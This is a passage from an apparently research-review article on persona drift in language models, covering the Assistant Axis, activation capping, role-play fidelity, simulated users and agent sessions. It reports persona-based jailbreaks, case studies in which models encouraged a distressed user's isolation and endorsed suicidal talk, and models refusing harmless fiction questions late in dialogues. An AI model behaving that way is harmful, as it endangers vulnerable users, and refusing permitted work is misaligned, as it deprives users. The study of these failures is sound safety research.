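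Subtracting two averages always gives some direction, so the axis needs independent support. Lu and colleagues searched for the direction along which the role vectors differ most, without using the default responses. In all three models, this direction was similar to the axis and ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at one end of it, but near the middle of the next nine directions.

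They also tested whether the axis affects behaviour, by adding multiples of v to the activations while a model was writing. When the system prompt made Qwen a debugger and the user asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When steered away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. So the axis influences which character a model presents, at least when researchers alter the activations directly.

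### Which conversations move a model

For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues wrote five user characters for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical talk about AI. One of the therapy characters is a perfectionist graduate student who turns to chatbots late at night, when their therapist isn't available. Each character had 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the set with three different models as the simulated user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case one model's quirks drove the result. The model under test had no system prompt.

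In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the Assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they drifted much further from it. This pattern held for all three models and all three simulated users, with some differences. Llama drifted more in conversations about AI's subjective experience than in therapy-like ones. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked it to write in particular creative voices.

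The researchers then grouped the user messages by meaning and looked at where the next response landed. Four kinds of message tended to come before responses far from the Assistant end:

- pressure to reflect on itself, such as a complaint that the model is "still hedging"
- demands for an account of inner experience, such as what the air tastes like when the tokens run out
- requests for writing in a specific voice
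- disclosures of emotional vulnerability, such as a user's account of hands that shook too badly for a pottery class

Bounded tasks, technical questions, requests to edit a text and practical how-to questions kept the model near the Assistant end.

Some of this movement occurs because the user asked for a different voice, so it isn't persona drift. The axis measures only distance from the default character, so it can't distinguish a role the user requested from one the model drifted into.

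The drift curves are also averages, so they can't distinguish a small fall in every conversation from a large fall in a few. A one-in-a-million bound depends almost entirely on the conversations that move furthest.

### The latest message or the whole history?

The mixture theory treats each message in a conversation as evidence that adds to a running total. Data from Lu and colleagues bear on this theory. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). They then used linear regression to predict, from each message, the position of the model's next response on the axis and the change in position from its previous response.

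The latest message predicted position on the axis well, with an R² (the share of variance the prediction explains) between 0.53 and 0.77, but hardly predicted the change in position, with an R² of 0.10. If position tracked a running total of evidence, one would expect something closer to the reverse, because the latest message would supply only the newest addition to the total and earlier messages the rest.

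A model with no memory would fit these figures better. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variance in position and the rest is independent noise at each turn. Suppose also that the positions predicted from consecutive messages correlate at 0.5, which is a guess. The latest message would then account for only about 12% of the variance in the change in position between turns, because the change also depends on the previous message and the noise from both turns.

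The regression can't show that history is irrelevant, though. A message from late in a therapy-like conversation indicates the kind of conversation it comes from, and often roughly how far along it is, so the regression attributes some of the history's effect to the message. Lu and colleagues note that the user's message depends on the conversation so far.

As a language model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them when it writes. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) edited these results without changing the conversation's text. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being, and shifted only the stored results for the model's own earlier responses, by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time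 without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered a judge's score for the conscious-being persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9.

So a model's earlier responses can affect its present character even when the latest message stays the same. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model in one conversation. The result is also consistent with the regression, since most of the variation across many conversations could still come from the latest message.

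The answer affects how a developer should test. If the hazard depended only on the latest message, a developer could collect messages from turn 50 of real conversations, send each one in a fresh chat and measure the failure rate. This would take far less compute than running whole conversations. If history matters as well, this test will give the wrong rate, probably one that is too low. The developer could easily check whether it does by sending the same messages with and without the conversations that led up to them.

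Even for a model with no memory, the tester would need to know which messages arrive at turn 50, and those depend on what the model wrote in the first 49 turns. If a model encourages a user to believe that it is awakening, the user will presumably send more messages about its awakening, which are the ones that move it furthest from the Assistant. A test with a fixed list of messages misses this loop because the messages don't change in response to what the model writes. Clearing the model's context wouldn't break the loop, because the user remembers the conversation.

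The loop can also bring a model back toward the Assistant persona. In one case study, the first message told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and its responses began far from the Assistant end. As the user asked for explanations and practical advice, the responses moved back into the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it refused in half of the reruns when the user asked about obtaining a fake passport, so the hazard apparently fell over the course of this conversation.

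### From distance to harm

Distance from the Assistant matters much for safety only if some of the other characters behave badly. To test whether they do, Lu and colleagues built two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 first turns. They followed each of these with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, which made about 1.2 million conversations.

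The second response was harmful more often when the first response lay further from the Assistant end, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Position therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Much of the rest depends on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

Responses near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. That is reassuring in relative terms, but it falls far short of supporting a one-in-a-million bound. Even if all 440 questions after a given first turn had drawn harmless answers, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate for questions of that kind would be 1.2% at 99% confidence.

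The researchers assigned these roles by instruction, so the experiment tests how a model behaves once it has taken on another persona. It doesn't measure how often ordinary conversation leads a model to adopt one. The evidence that organic drift leads to harm comes from a few case studies, the starkest of which involves a distressed user.

In that conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama at first replied that its goal was to provide assistance. Later it told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and its position gradually moved away from the Assistant end. The user eventually wrote that they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else, then that they wanted to leave the world behind. Llama endorsed this as an escape from pain and did not treat it as an emergency.

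Qwen failed in similar ways. It promised "I will be with you forever" to a user who was cutting off everyone else, and didn't suggest other company. In a conversation about AI consciousness, it called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures occur. The harm also built up over many messages, which makes it hard to identify one response as the failure. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which examines delusion-related language in conversations with chatbots, warns more generally that individually benign responses can together reinforce a belief.

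### Holding a model near the Assistant end

If drift along the axis contributes to these failures, preventing the drift might prevent some of them. Lu and colleagues tried this with a method they call activation capping, which changes the activation h at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length one. The cap sets a lower limit, τ, on this position. If the position is at or above τ, the minimum in the formula is zero and h stays the same. If τ is 10 and the position is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6v and the position becomes 10.

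The researchers tried several values of τ and several layer ranges on Qwen and Llama, and got the best results with τ close to the average position of an ordinary Assistant response. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Anthropic's own summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%.

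The true benefit may be a little smaller than either figure, because the researchers picked the settings that did best on these same tests. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%.

Capping also improved the responses in the case studies. With capping, Llama recognised the user's words as signs of serious distress and gently suggested seeking connection with other people. But the researchers replayed the original user messages word for word, so the user never reacted to the better answers. A real person might have calmed down or pushed harder for the companion they wanted.

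Activation capping guarantees that the position at the capped layers never falls below τ, whatever the context or length of the conversation. Few claims about language models hold in the worst case like this. But the guarantee covers a number inside the network, and for several reasons it may not extend to what the model writes.

The formula changes the activation in one direction and leaves thousands of others unchanged. The angel and the demon have similar positions on the axis, so they must differ mostly in those other directions. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation among their role vectors. They also think that a single straight direction probably misses some of the Assistant persona, and that some of the persona is probably in the network's weights and doesn't show up in its activations. *Many Are My Names*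 (2026) builds a similar direction from Assistant and role-play activations, but treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true Assistant direction. In that study, amplifying certain internal features moved a model along the scale even though most of those features were almost inactive when it answered as the Assistant.

Staying near the Assistant also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. When Lu and colleagues asked the harmful questions with no jailbreak and no assigned role, 0.5% to 4.5% of responses were still harmful. The cap leaves the softmax in place, so it can't reduce the probability of a harmful response to zero.

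To establish a behavioural bound, a developer would have to count the capped model's failures in long, realistic conversations, as with a filtered model. The cap might well lower that count. The developer would also want to check how the cap affects fiction, which none of the four capability tests covered.

### Do conversations settle into a few states?

Trajectories might be easier to cover if most of them ended in a small number of recognisable states. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* looks for such states in debates between two models, with nobody playing a human user. For 20 turns, one model supports a position on a controversial policy topic and the other opposes it. The study covers 20 topics and compares self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, with debates between different models. The researchers converted each response into an embedding and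 subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that subject matter would not dominate the comparison.

The self-play debates started in a shared region, but each model then headed towards a region of its own. The researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds, and these ended in similar places. The models still separated when the researchers told both copies to discuss the topic without taking sides.

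The end states are mostly conversational habits. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the discussion itself far more than the other models did. Grok 4.1 agreed least and rebutted most, while Nvidia's Nemotron used forceful language but often agreed. *Attractor States* also cites a better-known example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90% of conversations between two copies of that model, the talk moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, an end state known as "spiritual bliss".

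One piece of the evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks. For each model, the researchers divided the average squared distance between its final responses and those of the nearest other model by the spread of its own final responses. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and the researchers took scores above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of both, so the score can never fall below 1. Two groups with identical distributions would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates are better evidence that the end states are real.

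Where a model ends up also depends on its partner. When different models debated each other, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than their self-play endpoints. Claude Haiku moved the least towards its partners' endpoints, about 27% of the way, and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, about 67%. The models also moved off the line between the two self-play endpoints, by roughly 0.8 times the distance between them, though some of this is presumably ordinary variation between runs.

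If conversations did settle reliably, a developer could measure the hazard in each state at turn 20 and use the same figure at turn 200. This works only if the state predicts the hazard, and a state defined by style may not. A model that habitually agrees warmly may be agreeing with a harmless opinion or with a delusion. The developer would also need to find the rare states. If one conversation in a hundred ended in an alarming state, a set of 20 debates would miss it 82% of the time. And if a partner model can shift the end state this much, human users, who vary far more, can probably shift it too.

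Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model's possible personas may cluster into a few stable regions, which would be a more useful set of states for safety. They see partial evidence for three: the Assistant, an "evil" persona, and one that claims to be conscious. They cite work in which models that had entered the evil region during a conversation were hard to steer back. If that is typical, most of the risk in a long conversation comes from the model entering that region at all, and testers could concentrate on measuring the probability that it does. That probability is small and depends on how users behave, so testers would still need many long conversations to measure it.

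### Newer models and more realistic users

Lu and colleagues used mid-sized open models because their method needs access to a network's internals. Gemma and Llama had no reasoning training. Qwen did, but the researchers switched off its thinking mode. They call for a replication on frontier and reasoning models. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, so outside researchers have had to judge closed models by their output. Ding and colleagues did so and found drift across 23 models from ten organisations, but they studied coding sessions, where the Assistant Axis study found little movement.

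*SimAI* (2026) simulated 42 vulnerable users in prolonged, emotionally charged conversations with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average risk score and GPT-4o the highest. The risk in such conversations evidently varies between models, so the failures of Llama 3.3 70B are a poor guide to how often a newer system would fail. A ranking of average scores also can't show how often the safest of the three fails, which could be once in a hundred conversations or once in a million.

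The design of *Lost in Delusion* (2026) could help separate the effect of recent messages from that of the earlier conversation. Each simulated user goes through 16 turns, and the last four always combine moderate distress with a risk of harm. Before that, the distress either rises steadily or stays at a mild or moderate level for eight turns. Each user also has a version with delusional beliefs and one without, and both begin with the same turns. If models responded differently in the last four turns depending on how the user had reached them, the earlier conversation would be the likely cause.

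All of these experiments depend on how closely the simulated users resemble people. In the Assistant Axis study, Lu and colleagues told each user model that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior" in its partner, and that it should not be polite, should keep most messages to two sentences, and should find something else to ask if a thread ran out. A real person in distress might write a page or leave the conversation. Such instructions probably produce more drift than ordinary users would. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, and the three user models gave similar results, but all three had the same instructions. A simulated user may also drift out of its own character, which makes late turns harder to interpret.

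The drift experiment is also limited by its scale. If a developer ran 100 therapy-like conversations and saw no failures, the 99% confidence upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 5%. Fifteen turns are also too few to show whether the drift in such conversations levels off or continues.

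## Experiments with assigned characters and role-play

Tutoring programs, games and companion apps often assign the model a character. To measure how long a model stays in character, researchers describe the character in the system prompt, run a conversation, and score later responses against the description. These experiments start from an assigned persona, whereas Lu and colleagues started their drift experiment from the default Assistant. The starting persona affects the direction in which the model drifts.

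### Eight turns with Llama 2

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. Two copies of the same chatbot talked to each other for eight turns, each with its own system prompt. For example, one might be told to reply only in French and the other to respond with lots of joy. To check the French speaker at turn 5, the researchers replaced its partner's fifth message with a probe question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the model answer again. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, in this case by the probability that it was in French.

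The researchers averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs of prompts. Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less, with a marked decline within the eight turns. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, though it had seen only the partner's messages. In the example above, the French speaker would become steadily more joyful.

The experiment is less about character than readers might assume. Only one of the benchmark's five categories of prompt concerns the agent's character, while the others cover things like answer formats and facts to memorise. Li and colleagues first called the paper *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, but later changed "persona" to "instruction", which fits the benchmark better.

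### Does the model stop attending to its instructions?

Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as the cause. When a transformer (the type of network behind these models) writes a token, each of its attention heads spreads a total weight of 1 over all the earlier tokens. The researchers tracked the share that went to the system prompt in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B, and plotted it for one head over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a response and dropped sharply between turns. If the head had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have declined smoothly.

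They then tried to reverse the decay with split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share π to a power k between 0 and 1 and shrinks the other weights so that the total stays at 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Split-softmax kept the model closer to its prompt but somewhat lowered its score on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked about as well, with better results late in the conversation and worse results early on.

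The success of split-softmax is weak evidence that the drop in attention causes the drift, because amplifying an instruction would probably help no matter why the model had stopped following it. Li and colleagues describe the drop as accompanying the drift and treat its causal role as a hypothesis.

Later researchers have mostly kept the attention-decay hypothesis and added to it. According to the literature review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Robinette and colleagues found that compliance with instructions falls with conversation length in several model architectures, and Patel and colleagues argue that attention can't become more selective as competing text accumulates. The review also suggests sycophancy as a separate cause, since it could draw models away from characters who are less agreeable than users expect. The paper's own results are compatible with attention decay, but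 its experiment didn't measure attention.

### A hundred turns with seven models

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested much longer conversations and more kinds of behaviour. They generated one long dialogue, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points from zero turns to the full length, and placed each resulting history before every test question. This method, which they call dialogue conditioning, let them ask hundreds of test questions at turn 50 without generating hundreds of 50-turn conversations.

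The experiments used two kinds of dialogue, each with 102 user messages. In one, the user interviewed the character about its childhood, values and favourite food. In the other, the user sent messages that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a request for a shortbread recipe. Seven models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000. Each model also went through the dialogues with no persona, as a baseline.

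The user's messages were the same whatever the model wrote. This avoids a complication in Li and colleagues' design, where the model's conversation partner was drifting too, but it also removes feedback between model and user. Each model produced only two dialogues per character and dialogue type, so all 450 safety questions at a given point followed one of the same two independent histories.

#### Fidelity to the character

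A judge model scored every response in the dialogues for the character's knowledge, its style, and the absence of slips such as the character mentioning that it is a language model. All three scores fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell further in the errands. That difference remained when the researchers compared dialogues with the same number of tokens, which counts against length alone as the explanation. None of the dialogues came close to filling a model's context window.

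As the dialogues went on, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers they gave with no persona. The researchers also looked for sets of words that distinguished a character's responses from those of the no-persona baseline. Gemini's Gaston, for instance, favoured "Magnificent", while the baseline favoured phrases like "As an AI". The character's patterns became rarer over the dialogue and the baseline's became more common. By the end, the number of patterns that distinguished the two had fallen by 41%.

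#### Following instructions

Playing a character initially made the models worse at ordinary tasks. In the interviews, the quality of their answers to general instructions rose to the baseline's level as the character faded. In the errands, quality rose for a while and then fell. The baseline's quality fell too, so something other than the persona was lowering it. These results depend on a judge that barely agreed with a human rater on this task (κ = 0.12), largely because both answers were often equally good.

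A second test used constraints that a program can check, such as including at least four different coordinating conjunctions. The characters also scored below the baseline in most turns of this test. Their accuracy fluctuated in the interviews and declined steadily in the errands.

#### Safety

The safety test mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a Python script. With no prior dialogue, the characters refused fewer of the harmful questions than the baseline did. Their refusals became more common over both kinds of dialogue and approached the baseline's rate. Asked how to kill a person as painfully as possible, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, began by recommending pressure points, but after 102 turns of interview it refused.

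In the interviews, the characters also refused more of the harmless questions. The same model, playing the witch Mary Sibley, was at first willing to discuss how to stage a massacre for a television show but refused after 102 turns.

The judge agreed almost perfectly with a human on what counted as a refusal (κ = 0.96). But it counted only explicit refusals, so a joke or digression in character counted as an answer. When a user asked how to "snipe" a local politician, Gemma 3 4B, playing Michael Scott, misread the word as "snipping" and talked about exposing out-of-touch politicians. This harmless response counts as compliance under the scoring rule. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from models dropping the comedy and giving an ordinary, explicit refusal.

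### Larger models and invented lives

An older study seems to show that larger models drift more. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal themes from a psychology experiment on how people become close. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the models filled in questionnaires covering 40 factors such as extraversion, empathy and attachment anxiety. The researchers counted a factor as stable if they found no statistically significant change.

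| Model family | Stable factors out of 40, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B), 6 (70B), 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B), 19 (8x22B) |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B), 16 (72B) |

The models in the main experiment had no assigned persona. The small models often replied that they were an AI, or explained a concept such as friendship without claiming to have friends. The larger ones described invented regrets, accomplishments and feelings, which became part of the context for later answers. So the larger models were quicker to leave the Assistant persona when asked about their lives. The count of stable factors is also a crude measure, because a model whose answers vary randomly will show fewer significant changes.

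Choi and colleagues then gave personas to two of the models that had drifted most. GPT-4o had five stable factors without a persona, and two or six with one, depending on the type of persona. Llama 3.1 405B had seven without a persona, and 10 or 16 with one. Part of that improvement may be an artefact, because each persona group had 10 conversations instead of 20, and smaller samples make real changes harder to detect.

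By contrast, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found in *Persistent Personas?* that larger models lost less of their assigned character, although even the largest lost some. The two findings are compatible if larger models are better at keeping whatever character the conversation has established, including one they introduced themselves a few turns earlier. Neither study tested that idea directly, and both used models that are now at least a generation old.

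### Which way the character moves

Over a long conversation, a model tends to lose its assigned character and behave more like the default Assistant. *Persistent Personas?* is the best evidence for this because it compares each character with the same model's baseline. A model that starts as the default Assistant can also drift away from that persona. Choi and colleagues found this in the larger models they tested, and Lu and colleagues found it in simulated therapy-like and philosophical conversations.

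Li and colleagues' chatbots moved towards their partners, so models don't always simply drift away from where they started. Drift seems to depend a lot on what the messages ask for. Requests for recipes and travel plans, which resemble the work that developers train the Assistant to do, weakened an assigned character fastest. Questions about childhood and regrets invite a life story, which helps preserve an assigned character but can lead the default Assistant to make up a past.

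If a deployer or user assigns a villain persona and it fades, the failure rate is higher on the first response than later in the conversation. A test on fresh prompts then overestimates the later failure rate, so a bound based on it is conservative. When a conversation starts with the default Assistant, the same test can underestimate the later failure rate.

Pooling the two kinds of conversation can hide a rising hazard in one of them. Suppose that 5% of a service's conversations start with the model playing a villain, and their hazard falls from 1,000 in a million to 100 in a million over fifty turns. The other 95% start with the Assistant, and their hazard rises from 0.1 in a million to 10 in a million. The average hazard falls from about 50 in a million to about 15 in a million, even though it rises a hundredfold in most conversations. A developer would need to bound the hazard separately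 for each group.

Villains also can't be relied on to fade. In *Persistent Personas?* the user never tried to restore the character after it slipped, but someone who wants a murderous companion can correct the model each time it breaks character or paste in the description again.

### Role-play that starts harmless and darkens

The experiments above provide little evidence about role-play that changes gradually, such as a story that begins as a workplace comedy and becomes a revenge plot forty turns later. In *Persistent Personas?*, the messages before the harmful test question were all harmless and did not build up to it. Lu and colleagues tested for harm after role-play by assigning the role in the first turn and asking the harmful question in the second.

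These experiments give some indirect reasons for concern. Li and colleagues found that their model adopted its partner's instructions from the conversation alone, and they warn that an attacker could exploit this. A user whose character grows crueller might make the model's character crueller in the same way. The larger models in Choi and colleagues' study treated invented details as established facts, so a grim detail at turn 10 could shape what the model writes at turn 30. None of the experiments showed that either effect leads to harmful output.

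A persona can also grow darker over a conversation because the instructions call for it. In the description of HAL 9000 that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used, he starts out reliable, grows paranoid, and tries to eliminate his crew. A model that played him faithfully would become more threatening as the plot advanced, and it would deserve a high score for fidelity.

A judge of harm would need the earlier turns to put such threats in context, and judges of role-play quality benefit from them too. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a character who ends every reply to an upset user with a question. Each reply looks attentive on its own, but the repeated pattern ignores what the user is feeling. The paper's evaluator agreed with human annotators about which of two models was more consistent with its role 67% of the time when it read whole sessions, and 43% of the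 time when it scored one response at a time. The comparison covers only five models and measures role-play quality, so we can't assume that reading whole sessions would improve harm detection as much.

*Lost in Delusion* varies the path to the same kind of ending, and a direct experiment could use the same design. Testers could write stories that reach the same dark request gradually or abruptly. They would also need versions in which the user asks for each step and versions in which the model introduces the dark content itself, because only the model-led versions would show persona drift.

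### Simulated users drift too

A simulated user is also an assigned character, so it can fade in the same way. If a tester sets up a desperate, suspicious user and that user has become calm and reasonable by turn 15, the later turns no longer test what the tester intended.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* measured persona drift in 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. A model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and each side sent 14 messages. Four judge models regularly rated the latest stretch of conversation for 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. In the 200 conversations without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

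Some of that fall could be natural, since a real student might mention losing their homework early on and then talk about something else. The study had no human conversations for comparison. Even so, after a drop of almost three-quarters, a tester could hardly treat the student at the end of the conversation as the one described in the prompt.

The researchers tried three kinds of correction. They repeated the full persona description, sent a two-sentence reminder of it, or had a second model compare recent symptom ratings with the earliest ones and write specific advice for the next reply. They used the first two either on a fixed schedule or when the score had drifted too far, and the third only in response to drift.

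| Correction | Average score at the start | Average score at the end | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full description | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Specific advice | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% applies only to the part of the conversation after corrections became possible, and much of the decline had already happened by then. Over the whole conversation, specific advice cut the average loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%. The model that wrote the advice was also given ratings on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, which gave this method an advantage in the test. Whether the student became more realistic in other ways is unknown. Waiting for drift before repeating the description or sending a reminder was no better overall than following a fixed schedule.

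A model simulating a user can also slip into its partner's role. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a personal problem and another play the person responding. They looked for echoing, in which one side takes on the other's role, as when a client who came for advice starts giving it. With an ordinary conversation history, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. The rate was 57% or higher whenever GPT-4o-mini played the client, and 41% or lower when either of the other two models did.

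Their remedy changes only the speaker labels. The software stores each message under the name of the side that wrote it, then relabels it as the model's own or its partner's before a model writes. The annotators found no echoing in conversations with this change, although a judge model still flagged it in 3% to 24% of them. Since relabelling leaves the wording and order of the messages intact, fading attention to the system prompt is unlikely to have been the main cause of the echoing. Confusion about who had said what is a more plausible cause.

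Relabelling had less effect on gradual drift. Luo and Laban asked the client about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation, and measured how far the meaning of its answers had moved, where 0 means no change. Relabelling reduced this distance by 0.006 to 0.042, and one of the nine comparisons showed no reliable difference. The measure also counts legitimate change as drift, such as a client sounding less worried about a debt after receiving good advice about it.

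That is a problem for every remedy that holds a simulated user to its starting description. A real person's distress can rise or fall with the replies, and a safety test needs to include both reactions. If a monitor keeps restoring the original level of distress, late turns will contain too many users who stay distressed whatever the tested model writes. Without correction, users may recover regardless of the replies. In either case, a failure rate measured at turn 50 describes a different population from the one the tester specified, and a confidence interval computed from those conversations won't account for the difference.

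Testers can at least measure drift in the simulated user by scoring how well it stays in character at every turn, alongside the model's failures. But discarding the conversations in which the user drifted could bias the measured failure rate. The tested model's replies may have caused the drift, and the model may have failed more or less often in those conversations than in the rest.

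## Experiments on long agent runs

Agents often work for hours with only occasional messages from a person, so researchers can record real sessions and test what a model does partway through without simulating a user. Ding and colleagues did this to study an agent's manner. Other experiments, mostly in simulated workplaces, test whether agents keep to a goal or a rule. An agent's manner, its pursuit of a goal and its adherence to a rule change under different conditions, so a test of one is a poor guide to the others.

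### Asking a question partway through real work

Ding and colleagues used a method called snapshot-then-probe to question a coding agent about itself without disturbing its work. They copied the session's context at a chosen step, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy. The original session stayed unchanged, so one question couldn't influence the next.

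The full set has 25 questions, but the main results use the five closest to the agent's work, such as what its favourite programming language is and whether it ever gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that states a personal preference outright gets 0, and one with the Assistant's usual disclaimers gets 3.

A long context might change the answers simply because it is long. The researchers therefore ask the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. The drift gap is the difference between the two averages:

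gap = (mean score after filler) − (mean score after the real session)

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 2.38 after filler and 1.67 after real work, a gap of about 0.72 before rounding.

The 57 sessions contain 169 compactions and came from 29 donors, who had used either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Because running every model on every session would have been expensive, Ding and colleagues tested 23 models at up to 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps, and then tested one model, Claude Sonnet 5, on all 57 sessions.

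### An early shift in manner

In the single session, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the models tested at all 12 points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B. Neither the developer nor reasoning training predicted its size. Of the 22 models checked on simple factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 showed no gap, so the real context had not just made answers worse in general.

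A small gap doesn't always mean that a model kept the Assistant's manner. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, which Ding and colleagues treat as a puzzling exception among the Claude models. But it scored only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 1.47 to 0.83 and counts as drifting strongly, although the two models ended with nearly the same score. A bound on behaviour would need to cover the final score as well as the change.

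Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. In the single session, the gap reached 0.68 for Sonnet 4.5 after one step, 0.64 for Haiku 4.5 by step 5, and 0.68 for Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real history. The change therefore looks more like a shift in register that almost any real agent work causes than like gradual drift. Testing for it would then take little compute, since a context of 25 steps would reveal most of it.

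The evidence that the shift doesn't grow later in a session is limited, because most of these tests used a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so the context didn't get longer as the session went on. In a rerun with untruncated contexts, the average change from start to end was only 0.01, but the 95% interval ran from −0.17 to +0.18. The average gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.165, so the shift could have doubled over a session without this test detecting it.

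Compaction made little difference. The gap shrank by 0.03 on average after a compaction, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.074 to +0.019. This rules out a full reset but allows a reduction of up to 45% of Sonnet 5's average gap. Sonnet 5 also shifts less than most models, so compaction had little to undo. In the single session, the gaps of four other Claude models rose about as often as they fell over the first five compactions.

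In September 2026 the researchers added three newer models, each tested on ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model in the study, at +1.20. Opus 4.8, tested in July, had a gap of only +0.04, so a measurement on one version of a model may be almost useless for predicting the next version's gap. The other two new models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had gaps of +0.16 and +0.01.

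### How much the shift matters

The judges' scores conflict on whether Sonnet 5 shifted at all. Ding and colleagues had judge models from five families score the answers from the 57 sessions, and the average gap ranged from +0.166 with the Claude judge to −0.116 with the GPT judge. By the GPT judge's scores, real work made Sonnet 5 slightly more like the Assistant. The consensus gap was +0.037, about 1% of the scale. The scores agreed better on larger differences, and all five judges ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

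Some of the evidence does not rely on a judge. The researchers asked models to "output one bash command, no preamble, no markdown", and a program checked whether they did. Four Claude models complied 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. Opus 4.1's responses were also typically seven to ten times as long after real sessions as after filler, which suggests that its behaviour had changed despite its near-zero gap on the personal questions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 for an exact string, such as a single word or a fixed piece of JSON, the real session had no effect.

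The shifts were mainly in the models' manner and stated preferences, and none of them amounts to harm. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly changed, with an average gap of 0.09 among the six models used for that comparison. None of the 25 questions asked for anything dangerous. When models had to continue the coding work, the real context slightly improved the details of their next tool call, probably because it contained relevant file names and error messages.

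This study and Lu and colleagues' work on the Assistant Axis seem to measure different things. When Ding and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end during its answers, the position on the axis recovered but the judge's score fell by 0.24. They tried this at one layer of one model, so it is weak evidence, but it could help explain why coding conversations looked stable in Lu and colleagues' study and unstable here. The difference in what they measure also means we can't infer a higher rate of harm from a large gap, even though Lu and colleagues found more harmful responses further from the Assistant end.

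### The 78-token anchor

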